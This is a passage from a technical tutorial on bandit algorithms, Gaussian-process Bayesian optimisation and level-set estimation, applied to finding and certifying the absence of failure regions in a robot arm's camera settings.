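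Deterministic yes-or-no verdicts also produce a flat top, but with a vertical drop at its edge that breaks the Lipschitz condition. The zooming algorithm can tolerate this drop because, as Kleinberg and colleagues show, their analysis needs the condition only between one best point and every other point. If the failure region contains a ball of radius 0.1, the centre of that ball is at least 0.1 from every safe setting, and L = 10 is enough. Smaller regions need a larger L, so the tester has to decide in advance how small a region the search should be able to find. The drop violates HOO's condition, which limits how fast the score can fall near every maximum, including those at the edge.

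### Regret that depends on a target set

Suppose the arm always fails when glare from a lamp hits the lens, which happens along a curve in the six-dimensional space of camera settings. Suppose also that the failure probability falls in proportion to the distance from this curve. Kleinberg and colleagues study this kind of problem, where f(x) is 1 minus the distance from x to an unknown target set S. If S has covering dimension s, a refined zooming algorithm has regret of order

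n^(s/(s+1)),

up to logarithms and a factor that is exponential in the dimension of the whole space. For the curve, s = 1 and the regret grows as √n, while the grid bound for six dimensions grows as n^(7/8). If S is a finite set of points, regret grows only as log² n. The algorithm doesn't need to know s, or even that there is a target set.

The rate is better than √n for isolated points because verdicts have little noise when the score is close to 1. Distinguishing a setting that fails 90% of the time from one that always fails takes about 10 runs, since a single success shows that the setting doesn't always fail. Distinguishing a 40% failure rate from a 50% one takes about 100 runs. The refined algorithm uses a confidence radius that shrinks faster when the average verdict is near 1. If even the worst setting fails only half the time, this advantage disappears.

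A similar result holds without the assumption about distance. If all the near-worst settings lie in a low-dimensional part of the space, the zooming dimension is at most the covering dimension of that part. Failures in a sentence-embedding space could lie in such a part, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

### The cost of not knowing the smoothness

The tester must know L to use the zooming algorithm, and ν and ρ to use HOO. *X-Armed Bandits* analyses what happens when the tester gets these values wrong. Suppose the score falls as distance to the power a near its maximum, and the tester sets HOO up for the power b. If b is less than a, HOO explores more than it needs to. The near-optimality dimension rises from 0 to d(1/b − 1/a), so the search is slower but still has a guarantee. If b is greater than a, there is no guarantee. HOO may settle on a lower peak and miss the worst failure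 for a very long time, or for ever.

Sampling cannot rule out this second mistake. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that L is a maximum over the whole space, so testing some of the points can give only a lower confidence bound on it. The slope could always be steeper somewhere between the tested points.

Bubeck and colleagues, who estimate L from a uniform grid, avoid this problem by assuming that f is twice differentiable and that its curvature never exceeds some number M. A narrow bump needs high curvature, so the assumption limits how large a bump the tests can miss. With m cells along each axis and no noise, their estimate is at most 7M/m below the true L. The algorithm doesn't need M as an input, but the regret bound depends on it. In one dimension with M = L, the bound is uninformative for budgets below about 44,000 queries, even with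 a setting of the algorithm that keeps this figure low.

Without an assumption of this kind, full adaptation is impossible for cumulative regret. Locatelli and Carpentier (2018), in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits*, proved that no algorithm can achieve the best possible rate at every level of smoothness without being told which level applies. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the score is highest in one known area and lower by h/2 everywhere else. If f is smooth, the algorithm should stay in that area. If f is rough, a bump of height h could be hiding in any of about L/h other places, and its top would be h/2 above the known area. Checking one place takes about 1/h² tests and each loses about h, so checking them all costs about L/h². An algorithm that keeps its regret on smooth functions below B cannot afford this when h is below √(L/B). On a rough function it may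 therefore miss a bump of this height, and its regret is then of order

n · √(L/B).

The less an algorithm loses on smooth functions, the more it can lose on rough ones.

Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, worked out exactly which compromises are possible in one dimension. He assumes a Hölder condition only between a best point and each other point, so the exponent γ can be greater than 1. The table gives the power of n in the worst-case regret. The last two columns show two settings of his algorithm, neither of which uses γ or L.

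| Hölder exponent γ | Smoothness known | Tuned for very smooth functions | Tuned for γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 1 (Lipschitz) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If we ignore constants, raising the exponent from 0.67 to 0.75 increases the number of tests needed for an average regret of 0.1 from 1,000 to 10,000. Not knowing the smoothness then increases the number of tests as much as adding a second dimension to the grid would.

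Hadiji's algorithm achieves these rates by zooming out. It starts with a short run on many narrow cells, and each later run is twice as long with half as many cells. In later runs, the algorithm can also repeat a random test from any earlier run. Using fewer, coarser cells reduces the number of tests needed to learn which are good, and the repeats let the algorithm keep using good points from earlier, finer grids. Liu, Wang and Singh (2020), in *Smooth Bandit Optimization*, extended adaptation to d dimensions with an algorithm that needs only a range for the exponent. It fits a linear or polynomial model inside each cell, so it can exploit smoothness beyond Lipschitz.

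*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) proved, with a construction based on Locatelli and Carpentier's, that regret also increases when the exponent is known but the constant L is not. In one dimension, an algorithm with the best rate for L = 1 has regret that grows at least as fast as √L on steeper functions, instead of L^(1/3). For L = 64, this doubles the regret. Bubeck and colleagues obtain L^(1/3) because they assume a limit on curvature.

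Other extra information, such as the highest score f*, can also restore the best rates, because an algorithm given f* can check whether it has reached it. A tester who is sure that some setting always fails knows f*, but often the search is meant to find out whether such a setting exists.

### Why simple regret adapts almost for free

The argument about hidden bumps works only if every test away from the best known area adds to the regret. Simple regret depends only on the point finally chosen, so the tester can try several assumptions about smoothness and compare the results. With 10,000 queries, a tester could run eight copies of HOO with different settings and 1,000 queries each, then use the other 2,000 to test the eight points they return. Each point would get 250 tests, enough to bring the standard error down to about 0.03. Some copies will return poor points because their settings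 assume far too much smoothness, but the tester can discard these after the final comparison.

Running several copies with different settings leaves a smaller budget for the copy with the right ones. If simple regret shrinks as n^(−1/4), a tenth of the budget makes it 1.8 times as large. The number of copies needs to grow only slowly with the budget, so simple regret increases by a logarithmic factor and the rate is otherwise unchanged. The same plan would do badly under cumulative regret, because a copy stuck on a low peak adds to the total with every query. Valko (2016), in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, describes one such method, parallel optimistic optimisation (POO), for functions whose smoothness is unknown. Since a tester with a simulator usually cares about simple regret, the lower bound of Locatelli and Carpentier is less of an obstacle to failure search than it first appears.

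When scores have no noise, the algorithm can increase its guess for L as it goes. Fourati, Alouini and Aggarwal (2026), in *ECPv2*, improve a method from 2025 called Every Call is Precious (ECP). ECP draws a random candidate x and tests it only if, for every point xᵢ tested so far,

f(xᵢ) + ε · (distance from x to xᵢ) ≥ the highest score so far,

where ε is the current guess for L. Suppose the scores at scaled angles of 0.25 and 0.75 are 0.2 and 0.6, and ε = 1. A candidate at 0.35 could score at most 0.3, so ECP rejects it without running the model. A candidate at 0.9 could score up to 0.75, so ECP tests it. After too many rejections ε increases, which lets more candidates through.

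ECPv2 stops ε from being so small that hardly any candidate passes. It also compares each candidate only with the lowest-scoring earlier points and uses random projections to compute distances faster in high dimensions. On a wide range of test problems, it matched or beat leading optimisers in much less computing time. Noisy scores still need a different approach. *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026) builds on Bubeck and colleagues' grid estimate to let several players search at once without knowing L.

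ECPv2 calculates distances faster, but the number of tests needed in the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

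## Gaussian-process models that choose the next test

The zooming algorithm and HOO use each test to judge only the ball or cells around it. Bayesian optimisation fits one statistical model, the surrogate, to all the tests so far. For every camera setting, tested or not, the surrogate provides an estimate of the failure score and a standard deviation that measures how uncertain the estimate is. The search is a loop:

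1. Fit the surrogate to the results so far.
2. Use it to compute an acquisition function, which rates how useful a test at each point would be.
3. Test the point with the highest rating, add the result and go back to step 1.

Only step 3 runs the robot arm, so the other two can take a fair amount of computing and still be cheap by comparison.

### From test results to estimates

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the scores at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The tester specifies a mean m and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the scores at two points. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

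k(x, x′) = a² · exp(−d(x, x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where a is the standard deviation before any tests and ℓ is the length scale. If the tests have noise variance σ², the estimate and variance at a point x are

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m),

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here y is the vector of scores so far, K is the matrix of covariances between the tested points, k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and each tested point, and I is the identity matrix.

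Suppose the tester varies only the camera angle and sets m = 0.3, a = 0.3 and ℓ = 15 degrees. Each test is now 25 runs at the same angle, so σ is about 0.1. The first test, at 70 degrees, gives a score of 0.6. The estimate there moves 90% of the way from 0.3 to 0.6, because a²/(a² + σ²) = 0.9. At 55 degrees, one length scale away, the correlation is 0.61, so the estimate moves 55% of the way, to 0.46. At 25 degrees, three length scales away, the estimate hardly moves.

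The formula for s² does not include the scores y. A surprising result therefore changes the estimates but leaves the same uncertainty as an expected result would, unless the tester also changes the kernel.

### Two rules for the next test

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed a rule called GP-UCB, which tests the point with the highest

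μ(x) + √β · s(x).

Like UCB1, it adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, and β sets the size of the margin. Expected improvement, an older rule, asks by how much a test at x would beat the best score so far, on average, if a shortfall counts as zero. With z = (μ(x) − best)/s(x), this is

(μ(x) − best) · Φ(z) + s(x) · φ(z),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

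The next table adds two tests to the example, with scores of 0.1 at 10 degrees and 0.2 at 40 degrees. It uses √β = 2 and a best score of 0.6.

| Angle | Estimate μ | Standard deviation s | μ + 2s | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.521 | 0.001 |
| 55° | 0.407 | 0.191 | 0.789 | 0.016 |
| 60° | 0.483 | 0.173 | 0.829 | 0.026 |
| 65° | 0.541 | 0.127 | 0.794 | 0.026 |
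| 70° | 0.569 | 0.095 | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| 75° | 0.561 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 0.035 |

If the tester considers only multiples of 5 degrees, GP-UCB picks 60 degrees, where the estimate is lower but less certain. Expected improvement picks 75 degrees, where a small rise would be enough to beat 0.6.

Suppose the tester follows GP-UCB and the fourth test, at 60 degrees, scores 0.8. The estimate there rises to 0.72 and its standard deviation halves to 0.09. At 55 degrees the estimate rises from 0.41 to 0.66. At 75 degrees it falls from 0.56 to 0.52, because a smooth curve that is high at 60 and lower at 70 is probably still falling at 75. GP-UCB then tests 60 degrees again.

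The theory requires a wider margin than 2. For sixteen possible angles and 90% confidence, the formula of Srinivas and colleagues gives √β = 4.1 at the fourth test. In their experiments, dividing β by 5 improved the search, which would reduce √β to 1.8 here. GP-UCB did at least as well as expected improvement on their simulated functions and on readings from temperature and traffic sensors. The choice between the two rules probably matters less than the choice of kernel.

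### The kernel as metric and smoothness assumption

The kernel divides distance by the length scale ℓ, so ℓ determines how far away a test result still affects predictions. With several parameters, the tester can give each its own length scale, such as 15 degrees for the angle and 0.5 for the camera's distance, which has the same effect as rescaling the axes of a grid. A parameter with a very long length scale can be ignored, because changing it barely changes the score.

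A Lipschitz condition rules out slopes above L, while a Gaussian process only makes them improbable. With the squared-exponential kernel, the slope at any point has standard deviation a/ℓ, which is 0.02 per degree in the example. Under this model, a climb from 0 to 1 within 15 degrees, or 0.067 per degree, is a rare event of more than three standard deviations.

The squared-exponential kernel also assumes that the score has derivatives of every order. Matérn kernels relax this assumption through a parameter ν. Smaller values of ν allow rougher functions, and the kernel approaches the squared-exponential as ν grows. The difference is greatest at short distances. In the example, the scores at two angles 1.5 degrees apart typically differ by 0.03 under the squared-exponential kernel, 0.04 under a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and 0.13 under one with ν = 1/2.

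Each kernel defines a norm that is large for functions that vary quickly relative to the kernel, and much of the theory assumes that the norm of f is at most some number B. Lee and Javidi (2025) link this assumption to the Hölder condition in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization*, showing that functions with a finite Matérn norm are Hölder-smooth of order ν. The case ν = 1 is close to the Lipschitz condition, and for larger ν the derivatives must be smooth as well.

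### Regret and information gain

The regret bound for GP-UCB depends on how much n noisy tests can reveal about f. Srinivas and colleagues call the largest possible amount the maximum information gain, γₙ. It is the maximum, over all choices of n test points, of

½ ln det(I + K/σ²).

In the example, testing the same angle 100 times gives an information gain of ½ ln(1 + 100 · 9) = 3.4, where 9 is a²/σ². Testing 100 points with unrelated scores would give 100 · ½ ln(1 + 9) = 115. Real searches fall between these values. Long length scales keep the gain low because most tests partly repeat information from earlier ones.

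The proof is short. With high probability, f(x) lies within √β · s(x) of μ(x) everywhere. The point that GP-UCB tests has an upper bound of at least f*, so its true score is at most 2√β · s(x) below f*. A test can therefore lose a lot only where the model is still uncertain, and a test at such a point yields a lot of information. The total information is at most γₙ, so this can't happen often. After a sum over all tests, the cumulative regret is at most of order

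√(n · βₙ · γₙ).

This holds when f is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process. If f is instead a fixed function with a bounded norm, the original bound for GP-UCB is larger, but other algorithms achieve about √(n γₙ).

For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, γₙ grows no faster than (ln n)^(d+1), so regret grows no faster than √n times a power of ln n. *Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (2026) proves a bound of nearly the same form for expected improvement. Srinivas and colleagues describe this dependence on dimension as surprisingly weak, which is true for very large n. But the power of the logarithm is a serious obstacle at the budgets testers have. With 10,000 tests and all constants set to 1, √(n (ln n)^(d+1)) is about 2,800 in two dimensions. In six dimensions it is about 237,000, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 10,000.

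For Matérn kernels, γₙ grows as n^(d/(2ν+d)) up to logarithms, and the regret of the best algorithms as

n^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)).

With ν = 1, this is the rate of the uniform grid. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved that no algorithm can beat this rate on every function with a bounded norm. They again use functions with a hidden narrow bump. With a smoother kernel, a bump of the same height must be wider, so fewer bumps fit into the space and finding the right one takes fewer tests. The next table shows how many tests they prove necessary for an expected simple regret of 0.1, again with constants set to 1. The theorems treat d as fixed, so the last row only illustrates the growth with d.

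| Dimensions | Matérn, ν = 1 | Matérn, ν = 5/2 | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 630 | 230 |
| 6 | 10⁸ | 25,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10⁶ | 6,500 |
| 768 | 10⁷⁷⁰ | 10³⁰⁹ | 10¹⁴¹ |

The difference between the columns comes entirely from smoothness, and using a Gaussian process does not improve the rate. Lee and Javidi show that the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, which uses no Gaussian process, has the same order of regret under Matérn kernels. Its guarantee is better for rough functions. With ν = ½ in two dimensions, its regret grows as n^0.83, while the known bound for Gaussian-process methods exceeds n, so it guarantees nothing.

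Functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process are easier than the worst case. For these, Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, proved that GP-UCB has regret of order √n · ln n under the squared-exponential kernel, with no d in the logarithm's exponent. The tests soon cluster around the maximum, where each adds little information, so the actual information gain stays far below γₙ. For Matérn kernels, he proved regret of about √n if 2ν + d ≤ ν². With the commonly used ν = 5/2, this condition holds only in one dimension. The constants also depend on d, and Iwazaki notes that the bound becomes useless if d grows even as slowly as ln n. If scores have no noise, as in a deterministic simulator with a graded judge, *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) proves that total regret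 under the squared-exponential kernel stays below a constant however long the search runs.

The average-case results assume that the function is a random draw, and a typical draw has hills of similar width all over the space. A well-trained model that fails only in one small region is much more like the flat function with a hidden bump, so the worst-case results may describe failure search better.

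### When the kernel is wrong

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study the case where f is outside the assumed class of functions but within η of some member everywhere. They prove that regret of order ηn is unavoidable in general, so the average regret per test never falls much below η. Their algorithms guarantee that the misfit adds at most about ηn√γₙ to the usual regret terms. With 10,000 tests in two dimensions and constants set to 1, √γₙ is about 28, so a misfit of 0.01 could add about 0.28 to the average regret per test.

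*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) reduces the extra term to ηn, up to logarithmic factors, for kernels that meet some further conditions. Its algorithm splits the space into regions and fits a separate model in each, which keeps an error in one region from distorting the others.

Because the misfit η is the largest gap at any point, it is small if f is slightly rougher than assumed throughout the space, but large if f has even one feature that the model can't fit. Suppose the arm always fails inside a patch and never fails outside it, and the patch is so narrow that every function in the class is nearly constant across it. A function that takes the value c there is wrong by 1 − c inside the patch and by c just outside, so η is about 0.5. The same holds for deterministic yes-or-no verdicts with a patch of any size, since no continuous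 function comes closer than 0.5 to both sides of a jump from 0 to 1. With η = 0.5, the search could lose half a point on every test and still satisfy the guarantee, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the search to find the patch, although it may.

Testers rarely know the length scale, so they estimate it from the results, usually by choosing the value that makes the observed scores most probable. This is risky when failures are rare. Suppose a tester tries six angles from 0 to 75 degrees, spaced 15 degrees apart, and each scores 0.05. Six equal scores would be a coincidence if neighbouring angles were unrelated, so this method gives a long length scale. With ℓ = 5 degrees, μ + 2s halfway between 30 and 45 degrees is about 0.7, high enough to justify a test there. With ℓ = 50 degrees, it is below 0.2. If the arm fails between 35 and 40 degrees, a tester using the second model has almost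 no reason to look there, and further safe results elsewhere will reduce the model's uncertainty even more.

The harm from a wrong kernel depends on the algorithm. Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021), in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits*, warn that a method which permanently discards points with low upper bounds can discard the maximum if the kernel is wrong in the early rounds. It could in principle discard the whole space. GP-UCB recovers more easily because β keeps growing, so the search eventually returns to every region, though this may take far more tests than the budget allows. A tester can reduce the risk by capping the length scale at the width of the smallest failure region worth finding. Like an upper bound on L, the cap has to come from knowledge of the system.

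### Hundreds of dimensions

Until recently, most researchers believed that Bayesian optimisation works only up to about 20 dimensions unless f has some special structure. Part of the reason is that the typical distance between two random points in a unit cube grows as √d. With ℓ = 0.5 and the squared-exponential kernel, the correlation between their scores is about 0.5 in two dimensions and 10⁻¹¹¹ in 768, where each test therefore provides almost no information about the scores at other random points.

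In 2024, Hvarfner and colleagues made the length scale grow in proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, which keeps typical correlations the same in any dimension. With this change and a few others, the standard method performed well on problems with up to about 6,000 dimensions and 1,000 tests, and often outperformed methods designed for high dimensions.

Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, traced many of the earlier failures to numerical problems. Software normally fits the length scale by gradient steps from a default value, which was about 0.69 in one widely used library. In high dimensions this value is so small that the gradient is numerically zero, so the length scale never changes. The acquisition function is also flat far from all tests, so the optimiser that should find its maximum returns one of its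 random starting points. The search then amounts to random sampling, and a tester who doesn't check for this may assume it does better than the 3/p rule allows.

One remedy is to make the search more local by starting some of the optimiser's runs near the best points found so far, with only about 20 coordinates changed. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that good results at around 1,000 dimensions come from this local search rather than from an accurate surrogate.

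Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, replaced the squared-exponential kernel with a linear one, which can represent little more than a tilted plane. An ordinary linear model fails on many high-dimensional problems because its acquisition function is always highest at the boundary of the space. They removed this flaw by mapping the points onto a sphere, and the linear model then matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, with a limit of 1,000 tests per problem. Its predictions were generally worse than the squared-exponential model's at randomly chosen points, but about as accurate at the points a search actually visited. A possible reason is that the search stays in a small area, where almost any smooth function looks linear, but Doumont and colleagues consider the question open.

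Researchers have since debated simpler settings of the standard model. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) reports gains from using one length scale for all coordinates instead of a separate one for each.

None of this contradicts the lower bounds, because the benchmarks compare the best scores that different methods find within a fixed budget, and nobody knows how far those scores are from the true maximum. A local search can do well on them by climbing from a mediocre point to a much better one. This makes local search useful for finding one bad failure, including in searches over text embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, but much less suitable for mapping the failure region.

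A local search also needs scores that vary from point to point, so that it can tell which way to move. On the benchmarks, nearly every point has a different score, so even the first random tests show which directions are better. But a model that behaves perfectly on almost all inputs scores zero on all of them, so the search has no direction to follow until a random test lands in or near a failure region. In hundreds of dimensions, a judge that gives graded scores may therefore help more than a better kernel.

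## Mapping a whole failure region, and what a search without failures shows

A search for the worst failure tends to keep returning to one place. Suppose the robot arm fails in 90% of runs near (1.9, 70°) and in 60% of runs in a separate patch near (1.1, 40°), and the threshold τ is 0.5. Both patches matter to customers. But once the search has found the first patch, expected improvement is close to zero in the second. A setting there with an estimate of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is very unlikely to beat 0.9. A setting beside the known peak, with an estimate of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.02, has a fair chance of beating it slightly, and its expected improvement is about 100 times as high.

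The tester therefore collects near-copies of one failure and uses many runs to distinguish nearly equal failure rates. Separating rates of 0.90 and 0.89 by two standard errors takes about 7,500 runs at each setting, although both rates are already far above τ.

### Settling for any failure

The easiest alternative is good-action identification, where the search succeeds as soon as it finds any point with f(x) ≥ τ. Cai and colleagues proposed acquisition functions that use τ directly. One of them tests the point that is most likely to be above τ, which is the point with the highest

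(μ(x) − τ) / s(x).

In the camera example, the scores are 0.1 at 10 degrees, 0.2 at 40 and 0.6 at 70. With a threshold τ of 0.7, the search tests 75 degrees next, where the surrogate gives a 15% chance that the score will reach the threshold. With τ raised to 0.9, the search tests 60 degrees instead. The estimated score there is lower but less certain, and only a score far above the estimate could reach 0.9.

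On standard test functions where about 1% of the space was above the threshold, this rule found a good point slightly faster than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The gain was larger in a simulation of a robot pushing an object to a target. When scores are noisy, a single high result does not prove that the search has succeeded, so the tester has to keep searching and return the point with the highest estimated score.

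Lenient regret applies the same idea to a whole run of tests. A test at or above the threshold adds nothing to the regret, and a test below it adds the shortfall, τ − f(x). If τ = 0.5, testing a setting that fails 30% of the time adds 0.2, and testing one that fails 60% of the time adds 0, even if the worst setting fails 90% of the time. Cai and colleagues also analysed a version that counts the tests below the threshold. They proved that an algorithm which discards points once their upper bounds are too low makes only a limited number of such tests, however long it runs. Ordinary cumulative regret, by contrast, keeps growing with n.

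The number of dimensions still matters. Let Δ be the gap between f* and the threshold. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 1, Cai and colleagues' lower bound on the number of tests below the threshold grows as Δ^(−(d+2)), the same rate as for finding a hidden bump. With constants set to 1, the bound for Δ = 0.1 is again 10,000 tests in two dimensions and 10¹² in ten. For Δ = 0.4, as in the camera example, it is about 40 tests in two dimensions and 60,000 in ten. A tester who will accept a failure much less severe than the worst one therefore has a much easier problem.

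But a tester minimizing lenient regret has no reason to look for a second patch, because rerunning one failing setting a thousand times adds nothing to the total regret.

### Classifying every point

Level-set estimation asks for the whole map, with every point of the space labelled as failing or safe. The usual rule, which Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, credit to Gotovos and colleagues, takes an interval around each estimate and compares it with τ:

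- failing, if μ(x) − βs(x) > τ
- safe, if μ(x) + βs(x) < τ
- undecided otherwise.

With β = 2 and τ = 0.5, the rule labels 10 and 40 degrees as safe after the three camera tests, because the intervals there end at 0.31 and 0.40, both below τ. At 25 degrees, halfway between these two tests, the interval reaches 0.52, so that angle stays undecided. The angle of 70 degrees also stays undecided, although its test scored 0.6, because its interval starts at 0.38. If a fourth test at 60 degrees scores 0.8, the interval there runs from 0.54 to 0.90, and 60 degrees becomes the first angle that the rule labels as failing.

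The next test should go where the label is most in doubt, which is where |μ − τ| is small compared with s. Taken literally, this rule gets stuck. If the true score at some angle is exactly 0.5, more runs there shrink s but never settle the label, and the angle can remain the most doubtful one for ever. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, prevent this with a small tolerance ε. Their method tests the point with the highest

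s(x) / max(ε, |μ(x) − τ|).

With ε = 0.05, an angle with an estimate of 0.5 and s = 0.01 gets a rating of 0.2. An angle with an estimate of 0.3 and s = 0.1 gets 0.5, so the search moves on to it.

Ngo and colleagues' method searches the continuous space directly, whereas most level-set methods work on a fixed list of candidate points. They mention the camera angle of an object detector as a possible application. They prove that after enough tests, any undecided point has a true score within 2ε of τ. This guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for each point separately and not for the whole map at once, so the map could still miss a small failing patch.

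### How many tests a map takes

*The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) analyzes how many noise-free tests it takes to find the boundary {x : f(x) = τ}. The map must contain the entire boundary and no point whose score is more than ε away from τ. This is stricter than asking for a small share of misclassified settings, because a map that misclassifies only 1% of the rectangle could miss a small failure patch entirely.

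Their algorithm divides the space into cubes and tests the centre of each. If the score there is so far from τ that the smoothness condition rules out a crossing anywhere in the cube, the algorithm drops the cube. It splits each remaining cube into 2^d smaller ones and repeats. For functions that satisfy a Hölder condition with exponent γ, this takes at most on the order of

ε^(−d/γ)

tests, and no deterministic method can guarantee a better rate. The proof uses another hidden bump, this time of height 2ε, which could sit in about ε^(−d/γ) places.

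A plain grid with spacing ε^(1/γ) achieves the same rate. Dropping cubes early can save many tests on a particular function, but in the worst case it saves at most a constant factor. Bachoc and colleagues note that the same argument applies to the failure region {x : f(x) ≥ τ}.

Extra structure can reduce the exponent. The table sets ε = 0.1 and all constants to 1.

| What the tester can assume | Order of tests | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
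|---|---|---|---|
| Hölder condition with γ = ½ | ε^(−2d) | 10,000 | 10²⁰ |
| Lipschitz condition | ε^(−d) | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
| The slope also satisfies a Lipschitz condition | ε^(−d/2) | 10 | 100,000 |
| The function is also convex | ε^(−(d−1)/2) | 3 | 32,000 |

Smooth slopes help because the algorithm can interpolate between the corners of a cube instead of assuming a constant score inside it. Convexity removes one dimension by keeping the boundary thin, so few cubes contain scores close to τ. For a failure region, the corresponding shape is a dome, though a few separate domes also work.

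The saving cannot go much further, because Bachoc and colleagues prove that for any continuous function the boundary between failing and safe settings has dimension at least d − 1, unless τ is the highest or lowest score. Mapping this boundary in several dimensions is therefore never as easy as finding a maximum can be. A maximum can be a single point, and on favourable functions a noise-free search can approach it with a number of tests that grows only as log(1/ε).

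In one dimension, the boundary may be a single point, and then bisection is enough. If the arm works up to some angle and fails at every wider one, each noise-free test halves the range that contains the change, so seven tests narrow 75 degrees to 0.6. Bisection needs only yes-or-no verdicts and no Lipschitz constant. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor, 2023) extends the idea to two dimensions with a series of one-dimensional searches. For the camera, bisecting the angle at each of ten distances would take 70 tests, while a uniform grid with the same precision in angle would need 1,280. But bisection assumes a single boundary along each line, so it could miss a separate failure patch at small angles without any sign of trouble.

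When test results are noisy, the number of runs needed to label a setting also depends on how close its score is to τ. With τ = 0.5, placing a setting on the correct side by a margin of two standard errors takes two or three runs if it fails 90% of the time, and about 10,000 if it fails 51% of the time. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise for a finite list of candidates. The number of tests depends on the largest value, over all points, of a variance term divided by (f(x) − τ)², where f(x) is the score at x. The paper's algorithm works in rounds and halves the gap it can resolve each time, so it classifies the points furthest from τ first. When the model of the scores is linear and correct, the number of tests nearly matches the lower bound for the particular function being searched, rather than for the worst-case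 function.

### When to stop

Points close to τ also make it hard to know when a map is finished. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, searches set to stop when no point was undecided often used up the whole budget, because noise kept a few points undecided.

Ishibashi and colleagues let the tester label scores within ε/2 of τ "too close to call". For every candidate x, the surrogate gives three probabilities: that x fails, that x is safe, and that its score lies outside this band. The smallest of the three measures the remaining doubt about x. The search repeatedly tests the point with the most doubt and stops when the total doubt over all candidates is at most 0.01. The probability that every label is right, including "too close to call", is then at least 99%. The proof adds up the chances of error at all the points, so with 400 candidates the average doubt has to fall to 0.000025.

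The stopping criterion was tested on three test functions and on measurements of impurities in silicon ingots for solar cells. It stopped the search once the map had ceased to improve, though it tended to stop later than necessary. An earlier criterion, which stops when simulated maps reach a target accuracy, stopped too early on some problems. Surprisingly, none of the acquisition functions, which choose the next test, clearly beat the simplest one, which tests wherever the surrogate is most uncertain.

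The reliability of the 99% figure depends on how accurate the surrogate is. In the earlier example with six low scores and a length scale of 50 degrees, the search would have stopped under this criterion and reported a safe range, missing any failures between 35 and 40 degrees. The method also needs a finite list of candidates, and Ishibashi and colleagues leave continuous spaces to future work.

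### A certificate that no failure exists

Suppose a tester finishes a search and every score is below τ. Under a Lipschitz condition, this can prove that the space contains no failure at all. Let M be the highest score seen, and let r be the covering radius of the tests, which is the largest distance from any point of the space to its nearest test. Every point x then has a tested point xᵢ within r of it, so

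f(x) ≤ f(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ) ≤ M + Lr.

If M + Lr < τ, no failure exists.

If L = 5, M = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, r has to be below 0.06. Suppose the unit cube is divided into m cells along each axis and the centre of every cell is tested. In straight-line distance, r = √d / (2m), because the corners of a cell are the points farthest from its centre. In two dimensions m = 12 is enough, so the certificate takes 144 tests, or 72 minutes at 30 seconds a test. In ten dimensions m has to be at least 27, so it takes 27¹⁰ tests, about 2 × 10¹⁴, which would last about 200 million years at the same speed.

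Better scores reduce these numbers, but not enough. If every test scored 0, each would clear a ball of radius 0.1, and the ten-dimensional grid would still need 16¹⁰ tests, about 10¹². Any arrangement would need at least about 4 billion, because a ten-dimensional ball of that radius has about one 4-billionth of the cube's volume. Changing the metric helps more. If the condition with L = 5 holds with distance measured as the largest coordinate difference, which is a stronger assumption, 81 tests are enough in two dimensions and 3.5 billion in ten.

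The certificate also requires true scores, but noisy verdicts provide only averages. To keep the error of every average below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the tester has to assume a highest score of 0.25 and reduce r below 0.05, which takes 225 camera settings. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then requires about 1,700 runs at each setting, for a total of about 380,000 runs, or 130 days instead of 72 minutes.

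Finally, the tester needs to know from something other than the tests that L is an upper bound, since tests alone cannot establish one. If L were 6 instead of 5, the score between the 144 test points could reach 0.55, and the tester could not tell from the results.

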